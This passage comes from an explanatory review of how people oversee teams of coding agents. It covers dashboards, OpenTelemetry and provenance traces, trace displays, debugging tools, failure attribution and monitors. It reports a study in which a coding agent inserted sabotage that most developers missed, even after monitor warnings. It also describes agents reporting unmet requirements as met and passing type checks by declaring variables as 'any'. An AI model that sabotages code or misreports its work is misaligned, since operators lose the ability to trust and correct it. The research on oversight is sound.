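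This resembles the loss of understanding that Endsley and Kiris found in people who left decisions to a navigation adviser. The evidence from ParallelPilot is a handful of comments, because the researchers did not test what participants knew about the code. If the effect is real, a dashboard could let a person follow more agents but make each intervention slower, because the operator first has to catch up. Long and colleagues recommend giving people a short path from a summary to the code and decisions behind it.

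The effect might also be larger in ordinary work. People can remember much of what they asked for over 20 minutes, but they would have more to reconstruct after a day of interruptions. The experiment also left out reviewing and merging code, the stage at which poor understanding would do the most harm. Developers who had to approve every change might complete far fewer tickets per minute, with or without a dashboard.

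An alert can fail even when it is accurate and the person sees it. Long and colleagues cite another experiment from 2026, by Ye and colleagues, in which more than 100 developers worked with a coding agent that inserted sabotage, and 94% of them failed to detect it. Even when a monitoring system gave explicit warnings, 56% accepted the malicious code, and some said they had not given the alerts much thought. Deliberate sabotage comes with plausible cover stories, so it may be harder to spot than an ordinary mistake.

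### Showing goals and conflicts

ParallelPilot checks for conflicts before the agents start, and the interface described in *OrchVis* (Zhou, 2025) also checks for them during a run. An orchestrator turns the operator's request into a hierarchy of goals, which the operator can correct before work begins. For a trip to San Francisco, the main screen shows goals such as the flight, the hotel and the itinerary, and hides the individual steps unless the operator opens them.

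When two results conflict, for example because the flight would arrive too late for an evening show, OrchVis highlights both goals and suggests repairs. The operator can compare the expected progress, risk and cost of each repair. Only the affected parts of the plan pause while the operator decides, so unrelated agents keep working. In the migration, a display like this might connect files 12 and 31, which a list of workers would show as separate rows.

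OrchVis gives each goal a score based on hard constraints, which the result must satisfy, and soft constraints, which are preferences:

*score = share of hard constraints satisfied + λ × share of soft constraints satisfied*

The weight λ determines how much the preferences count, and the combined score can hide a broken hard constraint. Suppose a goal has four hard constraints and two preferences, and λ is 0.5. A result that satisfies all the hard constraints and neither preference scores 1 + 0 = 1. One that breaks a hard constraint but satisfies one preference scores 0.75 + 0.25, which is also 1. OrchVis also reports a separate yes-or-no result for each goal, which is needed to tell these cases apart. When the evidence for a goal is ordinary text or an image, a language model first converts it into data, and a mistake in that conversion could also make an unmet goal look complete.

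OrchVis is a design for showing how agents' work fits together. Zhou did not test it with users, leaving that for future work, so there is no evidence yet that operators understand more or make better decisions when they use it.

### Using short waits

While OrchVis hides detail until there is a problem, Pu and colleagues tried to keep people involved in the details of a single agent's work. They studied waits of a few minutes, too long to watch the agent comfortably but too short to start another substantial task.

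An interview study covered 12 people at a large technology company who used agents every day. Ten often watched the agent work, and one had stopped a run after seeing the agent look in the wrong folder. But most found the record of its reasoning hard to follow, and watching often felt like a waste of time. Eleven switched to other work while they waited, and seven looked at their phones or social media. They could get absorbed in these for longer than they intended. One participant said they missed the end of runs "all the time", even when they were watching for it.

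Pu and colleagues then built Sidecar, a second chat beside the main conversation. It reads the agent's run, points out decisions the agent has made without being told to, and suggests ideas to explore. The user can discuss these with Sidecar, but it cannot change the main agent's work unless the user passes something on.

Sixteen people used Sidecar while making a web app and a video, and also did similar tasks without it. With Sidecar, they spent less time away from their task while waiting. They also felt that their attention was less fragmented and that they were more involved in what the agent was doing. Some discovered choices they had forgotten to specify and would otherwise have noticed only in the finished product, when changing them would have taken another run.

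The extra involvement took effort, and participants reported a higher mental workload with Sidecar. They welcomed having to think more about the task itself, but they also had to interpret the suggestions and relate them to the agent's current work. Suggestions about steps too far ahead were especially tiring.

While an operator waits for an agent, ParallelPilot helps them turn to another one, whereas Sidecar encourages them to keep thinking about the same one. For 40 routine file conversions, moving on is probably the better use of the wait. If one agent is redesigning the login system, the operator may do better to stay with it and run fewer agents.

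## What do provenance traces record, and what do they leave out?

An operator who lets the 40-file migration run unwatched depends afterwards on what the software recorded during the run.

### How a trace is assembled

Claude Code and many other agent tools can export traces through OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for recording what software does. According to OpenTelemetry's *Traces*, each operation produces a span, which contains its own identifier, its trace's identifier, start and end times, and attributes such as the name of a tool. Every span except the root also contains the identifier of its parent, the span that led to it. A program can gather spans from several computers and use the parent identifiers to arrange them into a tree.

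Any kind of software can produce such a trace, so OpenTelemetry has separate conventions that give AI agents' operations standard names. In its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a `create_agent` span covers setting up an agent, usually on a remote service, and an `invoke_agent` span covers calling an agent to do a task. An `invoke_workflow` span covers a coordinated process involving several agents, and an `execute_tool` span covers one use of a tool.

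OpenTelemetry's GenAI conventions are still changing. OpenTelemetry moved them to their own repository in June 2026. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reported that they still had "Development" status and no official release as of 21 August. OpenTelemetry tells makers of existing tools not to switch to newer versions by default, so two products may use different names for the same operation.

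Suppose three of the migration's workers convert files 5, 12 and 31, and the worker on file 31 stalls once. A script is the orchestrator, and the workers share one copy of the files. A shortened trace might look like this:

| Span | Parent | Operation | Worker ID | What it covers | Minutes |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 1 | None | `invoke_workflow` | None | The whole run | 0–14 |
| 2 | 1 | `invoke_agent` | A | File 5 | 0–6 |
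| 3 | 1 | `invoke_agent` | B | File 12 | 0–7 |
| 4 | 3 | `execute_tool` | B | Edit to file 12 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | `invoke_agent` | C | File 31, first attempt | 0–5 |
| 6 | 1 | `invoke_agent` | C | File 31, second attempt | 5–14 |
| 7 | 6 | `execute_tool` | C | Reading file 12 | 8 |

### Counting workers in a trace

To count the workers, a program can start at the root, follow the parent links to every `invoke_agent` span, and count the different worker IDs. In this trace it finds three. Several problems can make the count wrong.

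| Problem | Workers counted | Reason |
| :- | :- | :- |
| The program counts `invoke_agent` spans | 4 | File 31 took two attempts |
| The second attempt gets a new ID | 4 | Worker C looks like two workers |
| The program counts names, and every worker is called "converter" | 1 | The names are identical |
| Span 3 loses its parent link | 2 | Worker B is no longer connected to the run |
| The company's storage discards span 2 | 2 | Worker A has no other span |

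Reused names cause trouble in real tools. Honeycomb, which sells software for examining traces, has a timeline that groups spans by agent name. Honeycomb's *Instrumenting AI Agents* therefore advises giving every agent a unique name, and warns that spans without a name appear under "Unknown". But its suggested settings for Claude Code name subagents after their type, so 40 subagents of one type would appear under a single name.

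A parent link can go missing when one program starts another without passing on the trace's identifiers. Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* describes this happening between agents and the separate programs that provide their tools, which can leave two unconnected traces of one action. Claude Code accepts identifiers from another program only when running without a person at the keyboard. According to Anthropic's *Monitoring*, interactive sessions ignore them to avoid accidentally joining an unrelated trace. A company whose own program opened three interactive sessions would therefore get three separate traces.

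Many companies save storage by sampling, which means keeping only some of the data. If a company keeps a random quarter of its traces, three runs in four disappear entirely, but the rest are complete. If it keeps a random quarter of individual spans instead, the chance that a worker appears at all depends on how many spans it produced:

*chance that a worker appears = 1 − 0.75ⁿ, where n is its number of spans*

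A worker with ten spans has a 94% chance of appearing, but one with two spans has only a 44% chance. The count would therefore tend to leave out workers that failed almost immediately, which may be the ones the operator most needs to find. Honeycomb advises against sampling data from AI agents.

The choice of software also affects what counts as an agent. In Google's Agent Development Kit, the orchestrator can be an agent with an `invoke_agent` span, so the same method would find four agents in the migration. In Claude Code, the operator's prompt has the label `invoke_agent` and the launch of a subagent has the label `execute_tool`, so counting `invoke_agent` spans would give the number of prompts.

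A better method for Claude Code is to count the distinct agent IDs across all the spans from one workflow run, which includes workers started by other workers. The "attempt" attribute is easy to misread. It gives the number of times Claude Code sent a single request to the model, so a value of 3 can mean that the connection failed twice, even though the worker never restarted.

### From execution to provenance

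An execution trace shows which operation started which, but it may not show what information went into each file. An operator needs both to work out why file 31 is wrong. In the example, worker B changed file 12 and worker C later read it. If B gave a data type the wrong name, C may have copied the mistake into file 31. The trace shows B and C only as two branches of the same run. OpenTelemetry lets developers link related spans, but these links are optional.

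Provenance connects the data itself. W3C PROV, a widely used standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, describes it with three basic terms.

| PROV term | Meaning | Examples from the migration |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Entity | A piece of data | The operator's request, the old file 12, the new file 12 |
| Activity | A process that uses or produces data | Worker B's edit |
| Agent | A person or program responsible for an activity | The operator, worker B |

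Relations connect the terms. Worker B's edit *used* the old file 12 and *generated* the new one. Worker C's second attempt *used* the new file 12 and *generated* the new file 31. The operator can follow these relations backward from file 31 to B's edit, then forward from that edit to every other file that may contain the same mistake.

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extended the standard to AI agents. It added records of an agent's tool use, the requests to an AI model that informed that use, and each request's prompt and response. These records join the same graph as ordinary computing steps, so a user can trace a result through both.

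One example is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. As the printer builds a part, sensors measure each layer, a physics model predicts the effects of possible settings for the next layer, and a program scores them. An AI agent uses the scores to choose a setting. Each choice becomes an input to the next one, so a mistake on layer 2 could affect thousands of later layers. With a provenance graph, a user can find the prompt and response behind a bad choice, then list everything that depended on it.

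The researchers demonstrated five such queries on a workflow that imitates the printer's, because the live connection between the sensors and the simulation was still in development. They showed that these questions can be answered from the graph when the records exist. They did not report what share of the agent's actions the system captured or how much it slowed the work.

### Following one line back to the request

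Suppose a line in file 31 broke the company's website, and the operator wants to trace it back to the original request. freeCodeCamp, a site that teaches programming, notes that Claude Code's exported data has no reliable way to look up a session by name. The operator would do better to start from the changed line.

With the right settings on before the run, the operator could trace the line in four steps:

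1. Find the commit, a saved set of changes, that last altered the line. Version control software such as Git can show this.
2. Search Claude Code's exported events for that commit's identifier. The matching event describes the command that made the commit and contains an ID for that use of the tool.
3. Find the span with the same tool ID. It gives the ID of the worker that ran the command and the ID of the workflow run.
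4. Find the tool result that contains the same run ID. It belongs to the call that launched the workflow, and that call's event has an ID in common with the operator's prompt.

The third step identifies the worker that made the commit, which may not be the one that wrote the line. If the main agent committed all 40 files together at the end, this step identifies the main agent. The operator would then have to search the run for edits to file 31 and compare them with the line. The file may contain edits from both attempts, because a stalled attempt's changes remain. The text of the edits would show which attempt wrote the line, but Claude Code's events cut off any value longer than 512 characters, so part of a long edit may be missing.

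The fourth step uses the run ID because the prompt ID could be misleading. Anthropic describes the prompt ID as connecting a prompt with all events until the next prompt. So if the operator typed an unrelated question while the workflow ran in the background, later edits might carry that question's ID.

The worker's instructions are in the messages Claude Code sent to the model. Claude Code exports these messages in full only if someone turns on a separate setting. Otherwise, the operator can look for the transcript on the computer that ran the worker, if Claude Code has not yet deleted it.

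### What the records leave out

Claude Code exports traces only if someone turns them on. With only the basic tracing settings, a span contains times, IDs and the names of built-in tools, but not the operator's prompt, the path of an edited file or the text of a command. After such a run, the operator could count the workers but not tell which one edited file 31.

Even with every setting on, spans appear only where a program creates them. Suppose worker B runs a command that replaces an old type name throughout the project. Claude Code can record the command, but it records file paths only for its own tools that read, edit and write files. A search for edits to file 31 would miss this change. Claude Code passes the trace's identifiers to the commands it runs, so a script could add its own spans if its developer built that in.

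An operator can estimate how complete the record is by comparing it with the files. If version control shows changes to 40 files and the trace contains edits to 37 of them, something else changed the other three:

*share of changed files with a recorded edit = 37 ÷ 40 = 92.5%*

This calculation leaves out actions outside the files, such as sending an email. It also counts a file as covered even if the trace contains only one of several edits to it.

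Errors can be present in a trace and still be easy to miss. OpenTelemetry defines the span status "Unset" to mean that the operation finished without an error. In Claude Code, the span for a tool call always has this status, even if the tool failed, and only a child span shows the error. An operator who looked at the tool calls without opening them would see no failures. Honeycomb recommends copying such errors to the parent span.

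Traces often don't show who authorized an action. Claude Code records whether it allowed each tool call and where the decision came from. If the operator clicked "Yes", the record shows this. But one value, "config", covers decisions based on the project's settings, the operator's saved rules, company policy, the permission mode or an approval earlier in the session. Anthropic states that the record does not indicate which applied, so the operator may be unable to tell whether an edit went ahead because of their own choice or a colleague's.

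Claude Code also attributes every action to the developer who started the session, so an edit the operator never saw, made by a worker three layers down, can carry the operator's email address. The address identifies the person responsible for the session, but it is poor evidence that they knew about the edit or approved it. The first implementation of PROV-AGENT has a similar gap, since the only details it records about an agent are its name and ID.

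The records cover changes of permission mode better. When the mode changes, Claude Code can export an event with the old mode, the new mode and often the cause, such as a keyboard shortcut. An operator who expected Claude Code to ask before editing could use this event to find out when it stopped asking.

### An agent's account and the environment's records

After finishing file 31, worker C might report: "I converted the file. All type checks pass. I renamed the type to follow the company's naming rule." The model generated all of this text, but the operator can compare the first two sentences with records that the model did not write.

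Version control shows whether and how the file changed. Claude Code's tool-call record shows whether the worker ran the type checker, and the checker's output shows whether it found errors. If the worker never ran the checker, the claim about the checks has no support. If the checker ran and found no errors, the claim is true, although the worker may have turned off checking for some values.

The reason for the new name is harder to confirm. A trace can show that worker C read the naming rule before making the change, so the rule may explain the name. But the worker might have chosen the same name without the rule, perhaps because it had seen the name in file 12. To test this, the operator could run the worker several times with the rule and several times without it. If it chooses the name equally often, the rule probably made little difference. Few operators would do this for a single line,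 but it might be worthwhile for an action that caused serious harm.

PROV-AGENT has the same limitation. In one of its five queries, the user finds the "reasoning" behind a decision about the printer by reading the model's response along with the scores the agent received. The scores independently record what the agent had to work with, but the response shows what the model wrote, which may not be what determined its choice. Wang similarly points out that OpenTelemetry's conventions do not expose a model's private reasoning. Claude Code always removes the model's extended thinking when it exports full requests and responses. Even if that text were available, it would still be the model's own account.

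An agent's account is still useful. It is quick to read, and it can help the operator find the right file or learn of a problem that no tool recorded. For example, a worker might write that it was unsure whether two types were meant to be the same. The operator can use this to decide what to check, then rely on the environment's records for what happened.

Those records are also more dependable if the agent can't change them. An agent that can run any command on the operator's computer might alter or delete a transcript stored there, even by accident during a cleanup. A copy sent to another system during the run is safer. Companies can choose where Claude Code sends exported data and prevent individual developers from redirecting it.

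### Reasons to record less

The details that make a trace useful are often sensitive. A worker's instructions may include a customer's name, and the result of reading a file may contain a password. Greptime notes that when a tool stores this content in spans, anyone with access to the traces can read it. OpenTelemetry therefore makes recording messages optional, and Anthropic warns that even tool inputs may contain sensitive values.

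Full records also take up a lot of space, because each request to a model includes the conversation so far. Suppose again that each worker's task takes 12 actions and 3,200 words. If each action adds an equal share of the words and takes one request, the exported requests and responses for one worker would contain:

*3,200 ÷ 12 × (1 + 2 + … + 12) = 20,800 words*

That is 6.5 times the length of the conversation. For 40 workers, the total is 832,000 words, most of them repeated. By default, Claude Code cuts off each request or response in its exported events at about 60,000 characters. It can write complete copies to files instead, but the company then has to store and protect them.

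OpenTelemetry's conventions allow a compromise, which Greptime says they recommend for sensitive data or large volumes. The company running the agents stores the content separately and puts only a reference to it in the span. It can then restrict who reads the content and delete it sooner than the rest of the trace. If it keeps the worker IDs, times and file paths, an operator could still find out months later which worker edited file 31, though perhaps not what instructions that worker had.

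## Do displays of a trace help people find an agent's errors?

A complete trace helps an operator only if they can find the mistake in it. Operators usually see a list of steps with summaries, a diagram or a set of screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested such displays most directly, in three studies. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had used AI agents before.

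The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser, runs code and reads files. Its screen lists the planned steps, each action with the agent's stated reason, and a short summary of each group of actions. Screenshots appear beside the list, and an icon next to an action opens the matching screenshot.

### Ten wrong answers out of twelve

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once, so they had to divide their attention. They could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser, and try again if they disliked the result. The table leaves out attempts that ran out of time or hit a technical fault.

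| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong results |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Put a Hawaiian pizza from a particular restaurant in the cart | 9 | 1 |
| Save all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site to a file | 10 | 5 |
| Calculate what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

The one wrong pizza order came from a participant who had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed three items as added, and the participant believed it without checking the cart, which contained only two.

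Many participants looked mainly at the final answer, and some opened the trace only if something in the answer seemed unlikely. One saw that the agent was not using an aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway. Participants also found the trace long and repetitive, and one said it was hard to go back if they did not check immediately.

Some participants accepted a result they knew was incomplete. One who received five of the six tuna recipes thought that was probably good enough. The researchers allowed for such changes of mind when scoring the results, so strict marking does not explain the ten wrong aquarium answers.

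### A sensible method with a wrong number in it

The aquarium question concerned two adults and two children, aged five and two, who would visit four times in a year. The obvious method is to look up the price of the passes and the price of day tickets, multiply the tickets by four and subtract. If two-year-olds enter free, the calculation is:

*saving = 4 × (2 × adult ticket + child ticket) − price of the passes*

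Suppose an adult ticket costs $40, a child's ticket $30 and the passes $250. The family saves 4 × $110 − $250 = $190. An agent that can't find the child's price and guesses $20 gets 4 × $100 − $250 = $150. Both calculations follow the same steps in the same order, with correct arithmetic. To find the mistake, the operator has to ask where the $20 came from.

These prices are invented, but Magentic-UI did make this mistake. In six attempts, it estimated the child's price because it could not find the actual price. Three of the six participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer.

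Other mistakes were harder to see because they were omissions, which a list of actions does not show. The ticket page had a box for residents of Washington State, and Magentic-UI left it empty, which amounts to assuming that the family lives elsewhere. Only two participants noticed this assumption, one because Magentic-UI asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the time. Ticket prices also varied by day. The three participants who noticed wanted to handle this in different ways, such as using the average price or the highest, so the right answer depended on the operator's choice.

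In the migration to TypeScript, a worker that guessed what kind of data a variable holds could go through the same steps as one that converted its file correctly. Some of the developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues took the shortcut of checking only the plan, and an operator who did the same would miss this kind of mistake.

### Three summaries of a finished run

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three shorter displays. The flowchart had a box for each main action and arrows for their order. The citation display explained the answer in a paragraph with underlined phrases. The specification display listed the requirements for the answer, with a check mark beside those the agent had met, followed by the agent's assumptions. In all three, clicking an item opened screenshots with the relevant part highlighted, and participants could still open the full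 trace.

Participants imagined that they had requested a task earlier and were returning to a finished answer. With each display, they judged three answers, two of which were wrong.

| Display | Success with wrong answers | Success with right answers | Average time per answer |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

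People did worst on wrong answers with the flowchart, the display that focuses most on the process. However, each display came with different tasks, so the flowchart's tasks may have been harder. The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 of 23 judgments, so a few judgments could have changed the order. The scoring also differed, because participants could answer that they had too little information, and the researchers accepted this for both wrong answers shown with citations but for only one of the two shown with each of the other displays.

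The participants' explanations are better evidence that a plausible process leads to overreliance. Six of the 12 justified accepting a wrong answer by saying that the process was reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical." Four pointed to the presence of supporting evidence, and several people did not look at every screenshot when there was more than one.

Removing the process from the display also caused difficulties. One participant said the list of requirements left the context "very torn apart." People opened the full trace eight times with the list, compared with four times with the flowchart and twice with citations. Participants liked the original Magentic-UI screen least overall, but on average they ranked it best for help with checking because of its detail.

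### Faster and more confident, with as many errors missed

The third study tested an interface that combined the list of requirements with the full trace. The interface marked each requirement with a green check mark if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red X if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking on a requirement or an assumption scrolled to the relevant text and screenshot.

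Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers in each set were wrong, and the researchers balanced the tasks between the two displays, which makes this comparison fairer than the one in the second study. Participants had about five minutes per answer, could search the web freely, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

The researchers report the differences as Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the individual values, corrected for small samples. They treat 0.2 as a small effect, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

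| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface | *g* (95% confidence interval) |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
| Time when the person found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 (−1.19 to 2.51) |
| Confidence when the person missed an error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

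People made 37 correct judgments out of 48 with the new interface and 35 out of 48 with the ordinary trace. The reported averages imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The improvement came from the right answers, of which people rejected two with the ordinary trace and none with the new interface. The new interface therefore seems to have helped people find errors sooner without helping them find more.

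The change in confidence is more worrying. With the ordinary trace, people's average confidence was 5.05 when they correctly accepted an answer and 3.64 when they accepted a wrong one, so lower confidence was a useful sign of error. With the new interface, the averages were 4.71 and 4.82, so operators could not have used their confidence to decide which answers to recheck. Twelve people are too few to establish the size of this effect, and the interval for it barely excludes zero.

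The green check marks may be partly responsible. The researchers made the annotations by hand and followed the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still got a check mark. An automatic version would repeat such mistakes and probably add others. Free access to the web may also have narrowed the gap in accuracy, because many participants did the task themselves, which they said they would not normally bother to do.

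The traces are now old. Those in the second study came from GPT-4o, released by OpenAI in 2024, and those in the third came from GPT-5, released in 2025. Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes, but nobody has shown that the remaining ones are easier to spot.

Participants also judged one answer at a time and had no other tasks. Checking 40 results at 221 seconds each would take almost two and a half hours, about eight minutes less than with the ordinary trace. Even a good display saves little time per result, so an operator who wants to check a large run needs to look at fewer results.

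### Tools for debugging a team of agents

Developers of multi-agent systems also need to find out why a run failed, and researchers have designed displays to help them. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool called AGDebugger. *DiLLS* (Sheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) and *InconLens* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) each present a tool of the same name. All three groups tested their tools on Magentic-One, a Microsoft system in which an orchestrator directs four workers that browse the web, read files, write code and run it.

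| Tool | Overview | How the user reaches the detail |
| :- | :- | :- |
| AGDebugger | A column of rectangles, one per message, colored by type, sender or recipient | Click a rectangle to scroll to the full message |
| DiLLS | A table of the orchestrator's plans, with the status, workers and progress of each action | Click a stretch of progress to see its operations, then one operation to read its log |
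| InconLens | A flow diagram of several runs of the same task passing through shared milestones | Click a link between milestones to compare what each run did there, then open the logs |

AGDebugger also lets a developer change an old message and restart the agents from that point. It saves each agent's state before every message, so it can return the web worker to the page it was visiting. The restarted conversation appears as a new column beside the original. A developer can then test an explanation of a failure, for example by making one instruction more specific and seeing whether the agents succeed.

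Six people from Microsoft with computer science backgrounds first used AGDebugger to describe the errors in a failed run, then used a version without the overview or restarts for another run. Their descriptions were equally good with both versions, although five of the six preferred the full one. They spent about 10 of their 15 minutes reading before they changed anything. The two logs contained 6,368 and 7,230 words, which would take an average reader 27 and 30 minutes, so nobody had time to read everything.

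Eight others then received a list of the known errors and had 30 minutes to steer a failed run to the right answer, and two succeeded. Participants rated the restart feature's helpfulness 4.9 out of 5 on average, but the study had no comparison group, so it is unclear whether they would have done worse without the feature. Agents can also respond differently each time, so a success after one edit may be luck. Epperson and colleagues suggest repeating an edit several times to check.

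DiLLS has the most encouraging result. Twelve developers each spent 20 minutes diagnosing one failed run with DiLLS and another with a chronological log. They reported an average of 3.67 failures with DiLLS and 2.25 with the log. The gain was clearest for poor plans and skipped actions, which are hard to notice in a long list of messages. Their confidence averaged 4.50 out of 5 with DiLLS and 3.42 with the log.

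However, Sheng and colleagues had no independent list of the true failures. They asked participants to support each failure they reported with evidence, but a higher count could still include more false alarms. Three developers examined each run with each display, and all three agreed on 58% of the failures with DiLLS, compared with 20% with the log. The higher agreement may mean that the diagnoses were better, or only that the developers followed the same labels.

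The labels partly depend on what the agents report about their own progress. One participant opened the details and found that the agents had counted an attempt as progress although it had got no further than the previous plan. This suggests that a clear route from the summary to the log is useful. The rise in confidence is harder to interpret, because in the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, where the right answers were known, confidence rose without people catching more errors.

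InconLens addresses a different problem, which is that the same request can succeed in one run and fail in the next. A language model proposes milestones that several runs have in common, such as finding a share price, and the developer corrects the list. In the flow diagram, a thicker link means more runs took that path. Green links mark success, red links mark failures the agents never overcame, and orange links mark failures they later fixed.

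A developer who had helped design InconLens used it to compare five unfinished attempts at rebalancing an investment portfolio. In the diagram, the developer found a stage where some runs had stalled. In those runs, the web worker had kept returning to the same sites until a CAPTCHA blocked it. In more successful runs, the orchestrator had switched to a script that fetched the prices. The developer confirmed this in the logs and proposed that the orchestrator change strategy sooner when a worker gets stuck.

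Five other specialists tried the same case. They found the tool useful and rated mental demand at 2.8 out of 7 on average. Yan and colleagues did not compare InconLens with another display or measure how many diagnoses were correct, so the case shows the kind of problem the tool can reveal, but not how much faster or more reliably people find it.

### From developers to operators

The developers in these studies had a large advantage over most operators because they knew that the run had failed. In the first part of the AGDebugger study, they even had the expected answer beside the wrong one. An operator with 40 plausible results first has to notice that something is wrong. In the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people missed almost half of the wrong answers. The studies of the three debugging tools did not test whether people notice errors in the first place.

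To use these tools well, people also need to know how the agents work. Some people using AGDebugger told the web worker to visit three websites before replying, which failed because that worker could handle only one step at a time. Nobody changed the agents' settings, apparently for fear of breaking something. These people were researchers and graduate students with experience of language models, and an accountant would probably find the tools harder to use. But the accountant may know much better whether the answer is right, and a display for operators could make more use of that knowledge.

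Developers and operators also want different things from a diagnosis. A developer may spend half an hour on one failed run because the repair will improve every later run. An operator who finds a bad file can often correct it by hand or rerun the worker without learning why the worker failed. But rerunning it can't take back an email that an agent has already sent.

The idea behind InconLens may transfer better than the others, because 40 workers converting 40 files resemble 40 runs of one task. A flow diagram with milestones such as "file converted" and "type check passed" could show at a glance that three workers got stuck at the same point. This use is untested, and the diagram would not show that a worker had passed the type check by declaring its variables as "any".

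### Asking a model to find the wrong step

In automated failure attribution, a model searches the log of a failed run to identify the agent responsible and the step where the run went wrong. Researchers usually measure how often it identifies the right agent and how often it identifies the exact step, which is harder because one agent may take many steps.

*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) defines the decisive step as the earliest error whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. In one of its examples, agents had to find which two birthplaces of US presidents are farthest apart. A program correctly returned Braintree and Honolulu, but the next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy. That misreading is the decisive step, and the later steps carried it into the final answer.

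Their method, BLADE, first estimates which earlier messages each step relied on. It then checks whether the agent used those messages faithfully, and labels each use as sound, a new error, or an old error passed on or repaired. Finally, it reads the whole log with these labels and chooses a step, which may be one it had not labeled as an error.

Early results were poor. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) cites results from 2025 in which methods named the exact step with 25.5% and 8.8% accuracy on the two parts of a test called Who&When. The test consists of 184 failed runs by two systems that used GPT-4o, according to *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026). In October 2026, Guo and colleagues compared eight methods on 1,228 runs, which came from Who&When and a newer collection, Who&When Pro. One of them,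 BLADE, was best or tied for best at naming the exact step in every group.

| Group of runs | Origin of the errors | BLADE names the agent | BLADE names the exact step |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Who&When, Magentic-One | The agents' own | 59% | 31% |
| Who&When, automatically designed teams | The agents' own | 67% | 54% |
| Who&When Pro, Magentic-One | Inserted by researchers | 84% | 81% |
| Who&When Pro, DyLAN | Inserted by researchers | 59% | 57% |
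| Who&When Pro, MetaGPT | Inserted by researchers | 65% | 65% |

All eight methods used the same model, Jev, which chooses between fixed options instead of writing text. The table shows which method works best with that model, and a stronger model might do better. In *DeFA* (2026), a simple method that reads the log step by step identified the exact step containing the error in 22% to 27% of the Who&When runs, depending on the model. It came within three steps in about 60% of runs. A result that close could still save an operator from reading most of a long log.

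For Magentic-One, BLADE's accuracy falls from 81% on inserted errors to 31% on errors the agents made themselves. According to *ReCast* (2026), the inserted errors come from Who&When Pro, where a single error was added to a successful run and the run was kept only if it then failed. The error behind each failure is therefore reliably known, but real failures often involve several mistakes. Run length also affects accuracy, which was 56% for BLADE on inserted errors in runs with more than seven agent steps.

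Inserted errors can also leave clues unrelated to the mistake. In 636 of the 811 Magentic-One runs, the altered message was the only one that didn't match the orchestrator's record of its instructions. Guo and colleagues removed that record before testing, but *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) warns that clues in the collection can inflate a model's score. The results on the agents' own errors are therefore a better guide for operators. If those results hold in practice, an operator who opened the step that BLADE named would find the decisive error between a third and a half of the time.

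Some failures have no decisive step, meaning one that made success impossible. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failed runs in which an agent served airline or retail customers, and could confirm such a step in only 66. In most of the others, the agent gave up, and the step labeled as decisive was the one where it did so. A rule that always picks the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time on these data, but did little better than chance on the failures with a confirmed decisive step. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a method can find decisive steps unless the method beats such a rule.

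*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that people may also disagree about where a run went wrong. In the aquarium task, one person might blame the step where the agent left the residents' box empty, while another might blame the start of the run, when the agent could have asked where the family lived.

### Choosing which results to open

Failure attribution, like the debugging tools, starts from a run that someone already knows has failed, so an operator would first need a way to pick out suspicious results. Asking another model to do this worked badly on the customer-service runs. Naagarajan and Streif asked a Mistral model whether each run had failed, and it labelled 99% of them as failures. Successful and failed runs could end with the same polite message, and only the final state of the database showed the difference.

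They had more success comparing the numbers inside the model as the agent chose each step with those from successful runs. Given one failed and one successful run, this method rated the failed one as more suspicious 79% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For failures in which no tool had reported an error, the figure was 62%. Operators of commercial agents usually can't see the model's internal numbers, so the company that runs the model would have to provide any warning based on them.

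Naagarajan and Streif recommend using such a monitor to decide which runs to review first, because many of its alarms are false when failures are rare. Suppose four of the 40 converted files are wrong, and the monitor flags half of the bad files and 10% of the good ones. It would flag two bad files and about four good ones, so the operator would open about six files instead of 40. An operator who recognized mistakes as often as the participants in the third study would notice about one of the two bad files.

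## How should an operator's awareness be measured?

An operator who accepts a bad file may never have seen the evidence against it, or may have seen it without realizing what it meant. The mistake looks the same either way, but a better display might help in the first case, while the second may call for training or fewer agents. To tell the two cases apart, researchers have to test what the operator knows. They already have several methods for this, most of them developed for pilots and air traffic controllers.

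### Four methods

Endsley's method is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). A researcher stops a simulation at random moments, blanks the displays and asks the operator questions about the situation, then compares the answers with the simulator's data. The questions cover perception, comprehension and projection.

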